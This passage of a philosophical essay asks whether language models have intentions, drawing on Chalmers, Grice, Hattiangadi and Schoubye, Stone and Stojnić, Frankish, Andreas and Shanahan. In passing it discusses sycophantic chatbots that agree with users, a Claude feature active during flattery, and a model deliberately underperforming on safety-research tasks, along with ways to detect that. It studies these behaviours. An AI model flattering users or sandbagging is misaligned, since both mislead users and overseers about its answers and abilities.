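Chalmers separates three things that an interpretation of a model might identify. A concept is an element such as "humans" or "kill". A proposition combines concepts into something that can be true or false. An attitude, such as believing or intending, is a way of relating to a proposition. These distinctions can make a large practical difference. A model in which "kill" and "humans" are active might represent that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Even identifying the full proposition doesn't settle which attitude the model has toward it, and believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

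He calls the search for attitudes propositional interpretability, and proposes thought logging as its long-term aim. A thought log would list a system's most important attitudes as they change. In Chalmers's chess example, the log records the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A log for the couplet might look like this:

- Belief: the first line ends in "grab it".
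- Goal: the second line rhymes with the first.
- Intention: the second line ends in "rabbit".

The rhyme experiments provide evidence for the word "rabbit" in the last entry and for its effect on the line, but much less for the label "Intention". If the model represented the word because a poet would probably use it, "Prediction" would be a better label, and the effect on the output might be the same.

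It is difficult to determine with existing tools whether these internal states are intentions. Researchers can train a probe for belief on statements they know to be true or false, but they have no comparable list of a model's real goals. Sparse autoencoders break activations into features without needing labels, but a feature that is active during a behavior may not represent a goal. Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model flattered people. Chalmers observes that a model can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery, let alone the aim of flattering. A model's written reasoning is in sentences, often with words like "I want" or "I should", but it may not match the model's internal processing.

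Researchers have made more progress in moving from concepts to propositions. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who used probes to detect names and countries, and another to detect which ones belonged together, to recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This partly addresses the binding problem, though only in a small artificial setting and for facts the model had read. Natural language autoencoders, which came after Chalmers's paper, produce something that looks more like a thought log, but a plan in their output may come from the verbalizer's training.

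A model's activations may also represent someone else's intention. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studies messages with a purpose beyond their literal content. Probes could detect the sender's purpose several layers before the model used it, and some models didn't act on it at all in their normal replies. For example, a user who asks what dogs usually die of may want comfort, and a model could represent that wish but reply with a list of diseases. Anyone logging these states would have to label the wish as the user's.

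### Weaker meanings of "intention"

Chalmers suggests avoiding some disputes by using generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents that a room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Such attitudes are useful because anyone who knows the target can predict when the heating will come on. The "rabbit" features could easily qualify as a generalised intention. But a thermostat has goals in the same sense, so we would learn little from this about whether Claude resembles a person who has decided what to say.

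*Intention Collapse* stretches the word further. It describes speaking as a function that turns an internal state $I$ and a context $C$ into an utterance $m$:

$$\kappa(I, C) = m.$$

The paper calls $I$ an intention. Many different states can produce the same utterance, so nobody can recover the whole state from the words. This reasonably describes how much information a model discards when it writes a sentence, and it may help researchers measure what information the model had available. But if the intention includes everything that leads to the words, the words can hardly conflict with it. When the receptionist says "Tuesday" instead of "Friday", her complete mental state did produce "Tuesday". To call that a slip, we need to identify her intention with a narrower state that "Tuesday" doesn't match.

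The broad definition also makes the rhyme experiments uninformative, because Claude's whole state at the newline would be an intention whether it contained "rabbit", "habit" or neither. The "refusal intention" in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* is narrower, so a claim about it could be wrong. But calling a probe's score an intention still assumes that the state it measures counts as one, which the probe doesn't establish.

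### Inner workings and behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside a model can settle these questions. Researchers typically list the features of a belief or an intention and then look for an internal state that has them. Friedman and Duede object that quite different attitudes can pass the same test. A builder might base a budget on the assumption that prices will rise, without believing that they will. Philosophers call this acceptance and distinguish it from belief because it should change with what is at stake, while a belief should change only with the evidence. A probe trained on true and false statements isn't designed to detect that difference.

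Williams considers commitment the weakest point in the case for intention-like states behind Claude's rhymes, partly because a rhyme that Claude doesn't choose can still affect how it writes the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people often make plans with a fallback in mind. For example, someone may choose a hotel that gives refunds because a friend might offer them a spare bed. Similarly, "habit" could have been Claude's fallback while it intended to write "rabbit".

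Claude could have had an intention while two rhymes were active, but this doesn't show that it did. Someone who prefers one hotel and keeps another as a fallback has both options open, but so does someone who hasn't decided between them. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "habit", as we would expect whether it had ranked the two words or was undecided. Friedman and Duede don't claim to know which description of Claude is right, and they think finding out would take a broader study of how the model behaves.

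Friedman and Duede compare this with research on electric fish. Scientists had studied how the fish responded to electrical signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produced much more localised signals. Testing these revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede want researchers to similarly vary a model's prompts, tools and conversation history, and to use severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested.

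Friedman and Duede give the example of a study by Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and recorded related choices, such as which utensils they picked. After the models read about or debated the subject further, their stated views often shifted, and their choices shifted accordingly. Friedman and Duede note that one can report this result without saying that the models believe anything. This makes the method useful for predicting what models do, but it can also leave the question of intention unanswered.

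Behaviour alone can also leave the cause unclear. Suppose a model does worse on a coding task when the prompt presents the task as safety research. The model might intend to do badly, or the wording might merely confuse it, and the scores could be the same either way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to find an internal state that differs with and without the safety framing, then show that changing that state changes the quality of the work.

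Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods have a role, so the disagreement is about where to start. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural and internal evidence for a model that has to reach a target on a grid. The paper compares the model's moves with the best possible ones as grid size and the number of obstacles vary, and it also analyses the model's internal representations. Anyone can work out the best route on a grid and count the wasted moves, but nobody has a comparable measure of how directly the words of a sentence lead to its point.

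## Whose intention would it be, and does the text need one?

Most sentences are meant to communicate something, but a speaker can plan a sentence without that aim. The receptionist might decide to say "Your appointment has moved to Friday" to test a microphone, and then say it. She would arguably meet all six criteria, since she has the whole sentence in mind beforehand and could report it, but she wouldn't be telling anyone about an appointment. A model might also plan its sentences without aiming to communicate anything.

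### What Grice asks of a speaker

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1957 that communicating requires a particular kind of intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* entry sets out his analysis. A speaker who makes a statement means that $p$ if she intends:

1. her hearer to believe that $p$;
2. her hearer to recognise that she intends this;
3. her hearer to believe that $p$ because of that recognition.

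When the receptionist rings the patient, she wants him to believe that his appointment has moved. She also wants him to see that she is trying to tell him this, and to believe it for that reason, since he can't see the diary. Grice contrasts this with a case in which Jones leaves Smith's handkerchief at a murder scene so that a detective will suspect Smith. The plan works only if the detective doesn't realise that Jones intends this, so Jones hasn't told the detective anything.

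To meet this standard, a model would need aims about what the user will believe and why. The rhyme and refusal experiments didn't test for anything like that.

The standard may be too high even for people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a station employee who reads out that the next London train leaves at 4 pm and doesn't care whether anyone believes it. The employee still seems to communicate the departure time. Children communicate well soon after their first birthday but don't usually pass tests of understanding false beliefs until about three and a half or four. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that people mostly speak and understand automatically, without reasoning about each other's intentions.

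Grice's defenders reply that infants may understand other minds earlier than those tests suggest. Grice said he was giving a rational explanation of communication, not describing what goes on in a speaker's head. If so, failing to find all three intentions in a model's activations would be weak evidence against the model having them, because psychologists might not find them in a person's brain either. But this doesn't make the model equivalent to the station employee, who can also tell a friend when the train leaves and want to be believed.

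### The argument that a model's words mean nothing

Some philosophers think that without the right intentions, a model's sentences don't even have their ordinary English meaning. Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a model trained only on text has had no contact with the things words stand for, so it can't intend to refer to them. A common reply is that people can talk about Aristotle without ever having met him, because they learned his name from others. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye offer a different argument:

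1. Words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" while thinking of the animal. Everyone else can see that the object in the window is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If that is right, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

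They don't require Sita to think about what words mean. If her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat", she has an implicit intention to talk about the animal. This is much less demanding than Grice's analysis and closer to what interpretability researchers look for in models.

### Does a sentence need an intention behind it?

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise. They describe a speaker who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. The speaker would lose the point in a trivia contest because the sentence was false. A meaningless sentence couldn't be false, so "rats" must have had its normal meaning even though the speaker didn't intend to use that word.

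On their account, which word a speaker used depends on which entry in the speaker's mental vocabulary the process of speaking selected, and on how that entry descends from earlier uses. This also explains Sita's case, since her mind selected the word for the animal.

The slip shows that a word can keep its meaning without a specific intention to use it, but the contestant did intend to say something in English, so it doesn't show that a word can have a meaning with no intention behind it at all. To address that case, Stone and Stojnić compare chatbots to a chess program. The program's outputs count as chess moves because its designers built it to conform to the rules, whether or not it intends to follow them. In the same way, they argue, a chatbot's sentences can have their conventional meanings.

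Pronouns are harder, because their conventional meaning doesn't settle whom they refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." They think that if a model wrote this, nothing would determine who was wearing whose glasses. Stone and Stojnić reply that rules of language fix what pronouns refer to, and cite the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People tend to hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, because it occupies the same place in its clause as his name. If they were simply looking for the speaker's most likely intention, they would choose Thatcher. This is good evidence that such rules exist, but it is less clear that one settles the sentence about the glasses.

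Others look for the missing intention in a model's designers. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* points out that a thermostat intends nothing but can truthfully display "The temperature is 70.3 F" because its makers designed it to state the temperature. ChatGPT's designers likewise built it to give true and relevant answers. Stone and Stojnić object that no designer decides what a chatbot's particular sentences should convey. The designers' purpose may explain why it is appropriate to judge an answer true or false, but it can't determine whether "bat" refers to an animal.

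Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, suggests judging models by theories of what gives language its content rather than what gives mental states theirs. This seems right, and it means a meaningful reply is weak evidence of an intention. If Claude writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence can be true even if Claude didn't intend to tell anyone that.

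### Could a model have the right intentions?

One of several reasons Hattiangadi and Schoubye give for their second premise is that a model converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or sport. But this is true only of the first step. Stone and Stojnić explain that attention then brings in information from the surrounding text, so the activations for "racket" differ depending on whether the topic is tennis or noise.

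Another reason is that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and cannot detect that its numbers stand for words. This argument may prove too much, because a brain also receives only nerve impulses, and few people would conclude that it can't represent anything outside itself.

They also compare a model with Sita when someone asks her how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She works out which places the question is about, remembers which train goes there, and answers because of what she remembers. They say that nothing like this happens in a model. But Claude's answer to the question about Dallas did depend on an intermediate state representing Texas. By their account of implicit intentions, this should support the view that Claude has them, if the state is about Texas. They would deny that it is, so the disagreement is largely about what it takes for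 a state to be about something.

Their point about randomness is stronger. The wordings Sita chooses between all express the same belief, whereas sampling can lead a model to give contradictory replies to the same question. When that happens, the model probably hadn't settled on an answer. But many replies are consistent, including most of the replies to harmful requests in Larsen's study.

Stone and Stojnić think chatbots produce meaningful sentences but doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. Developers train chatbots to produce text that human raters prefer, and this doesn't guarantee that a chatbot aims to convey any particular claim. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds, "I think it's P." A flattering chatbot might reply "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, because raters like the word "yes". This shows that training could make a chatbot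 choose words because raters like them rather than for what they convey, but not that it always does. Evolution favoured whatever helped people survive and reproduce, yet people came to want to tell each other things.

### Talking as a game

Frankish tries to be as generous to models as possible by taking an interpretationist view. In one conversation, ChatGPT said that the novelist Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that he wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, and that an admirer who wanted to see where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks one could predict these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married there.

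A belief doesn't explain why ChatGPT says anything, though. People inform and warn each other because they are social creatures who depend on cooperation. ChatGPT has no needs that informing someone would meet, so Frankish sees no grounds for saying it wants to inform anyone. But it would also be odd to treat ChatGPT as a rational agent that says things for no reason.

Frankish's solution is to attribute a single desire to ChatGPT, to play "the chat game". The player receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that are cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A chess computer similarly has no need to win, but treating it as wanting to play chess is useful. On this view, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it took this to be a good move. It would then have a reason to produce the sentence but no intention to tell the user anything,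 much like the receptionist testing the microphone.

One could interpret people's conversations as moves in the same game. Frankish replies that people's words fit into a much wider pattern of behaviour, which only a wider range of desires can explain. That is a good reason to distinguish people from a chatbot that only produces text, but a weaker reason to distinguish them from AI agents that also take actions. Suppose a coding agent asks the user which database to change, waits for the answer, and then changes that one. A desire to find out which database the user means would explain both the question and the actions that follow. The agent could still be playing a more complicated game, but that is no longer obviously the simpler explanation.

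### The intentions of an imagined author

Even if a model contains a plan for a sentence, the plan might not be the model's own. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that to predict text well, a model must infer what the text's likely author believes and wants. He demonstrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article is written by a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions.

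Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. A probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's state after five tokens. When he started the network in the average state for articles by the first type of author, 89% of what it produced fitted that type. The network could therefore write as a particular author, but Andreas says the network as a whole clearly had no communicative intention, because its beliefs changed from one article to the next.

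Radford and colleagues (2017) found something similar in a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at an extreme value controlled which kind of review the network wrote. Andreas interprets the unit as representing the reviewer's intention to express an attitude. But it may represent only the tone of the text, and changing it would probably have the same effect in either case.

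A person normally has some intention before choosing words, but Andreas notes that a model doesn't start out committed to any particular beliefs. If it is writing about rutabagas and happens to sample the word "sentient", it then has to predict what else someone who believes that rutabagas are sentient would say. In this case the model infers the author from words it has already written, and the inferred author shapes only the words that follow.

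A prompt can specify an author before the model writes anything. Lin and colleagues (2022) asked models questions that people on the internet often get wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% with a prompt that contained conspiracy theories. Professor Smith's aim of telling the truth seems to have influenced the answers, but he was a character in the prompt.

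### The actor and the part

Murray Shanahan and colleagues have similarly described chatbots as playing a character. An actor who plays a receptionist can say "I've put you down for Friday at ten" without intending to tell anyone about an appointment. The actor has other intentions, such as speaking clearly enough for the back row to hear. If the scenery caught fire, the actor would stop, even though nothing in the play gives the receptionist a reason to. We can distinguish the actor's intentions from the character's because they respond to different things.

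A similar test might work for a model. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a receptionist lies to a patient. The model would probably need to represent her intention to deceive him, and that representation would guide her lines. To find out whose intention it was, researchers could strengthen the representation and see whether this affected only what the receptionist says or also what the model tells the user. If it affected both, they would still have to find out how the model normally connects the intention to one speaker and not the other, which is another form of the binding problem.

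Developers now train chatbots to reply as a fairly consistent character, a helpful assistant, which weakens Andreas's reason for denying that the network as a whole is an agent. Even so, consistency isn't enough to make an intention the model's own. If every author of his encyclopedia had held the same beliefs, the network's articles would have been consistent with each other, but it would still only have been predicting what such an author would write.

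The rewards developers give the model for its own replies matter more. Given Williams's point about function, they could make a state in the model more than a prediction of someone else's words. Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiment with Llama also gives some evidence that chat training makes replies more settled in advance.

If a model has an intention behind a particular sentence, the best candidate for its owner is usually the assistant, even if the assistant is just another part the model plays. A human actor has a life outside the theatre, whereas it is harder to say what would be left of a model without its characters. The desire to play the chat game might be common to all of them, but it is too general to explain why a model writes one sentence and not another. Calling the assistant a part adds little unless something else in the model has different aims. The assistant is easier to displace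 than a person, however, since a prompt can sometimes replace it with a character who has different aims.

Frankish also asks which physical or abstract thing would have these states, and suggests it might be the short-lived activity that a single chat session creates. This fits sentence-level intentions well. The same model can talk to thousands of people at once, telling one that an appointment has moved to Friday and another that theirs hasn't moved. This isn't indecision, because each intention belongs to a different conversation.
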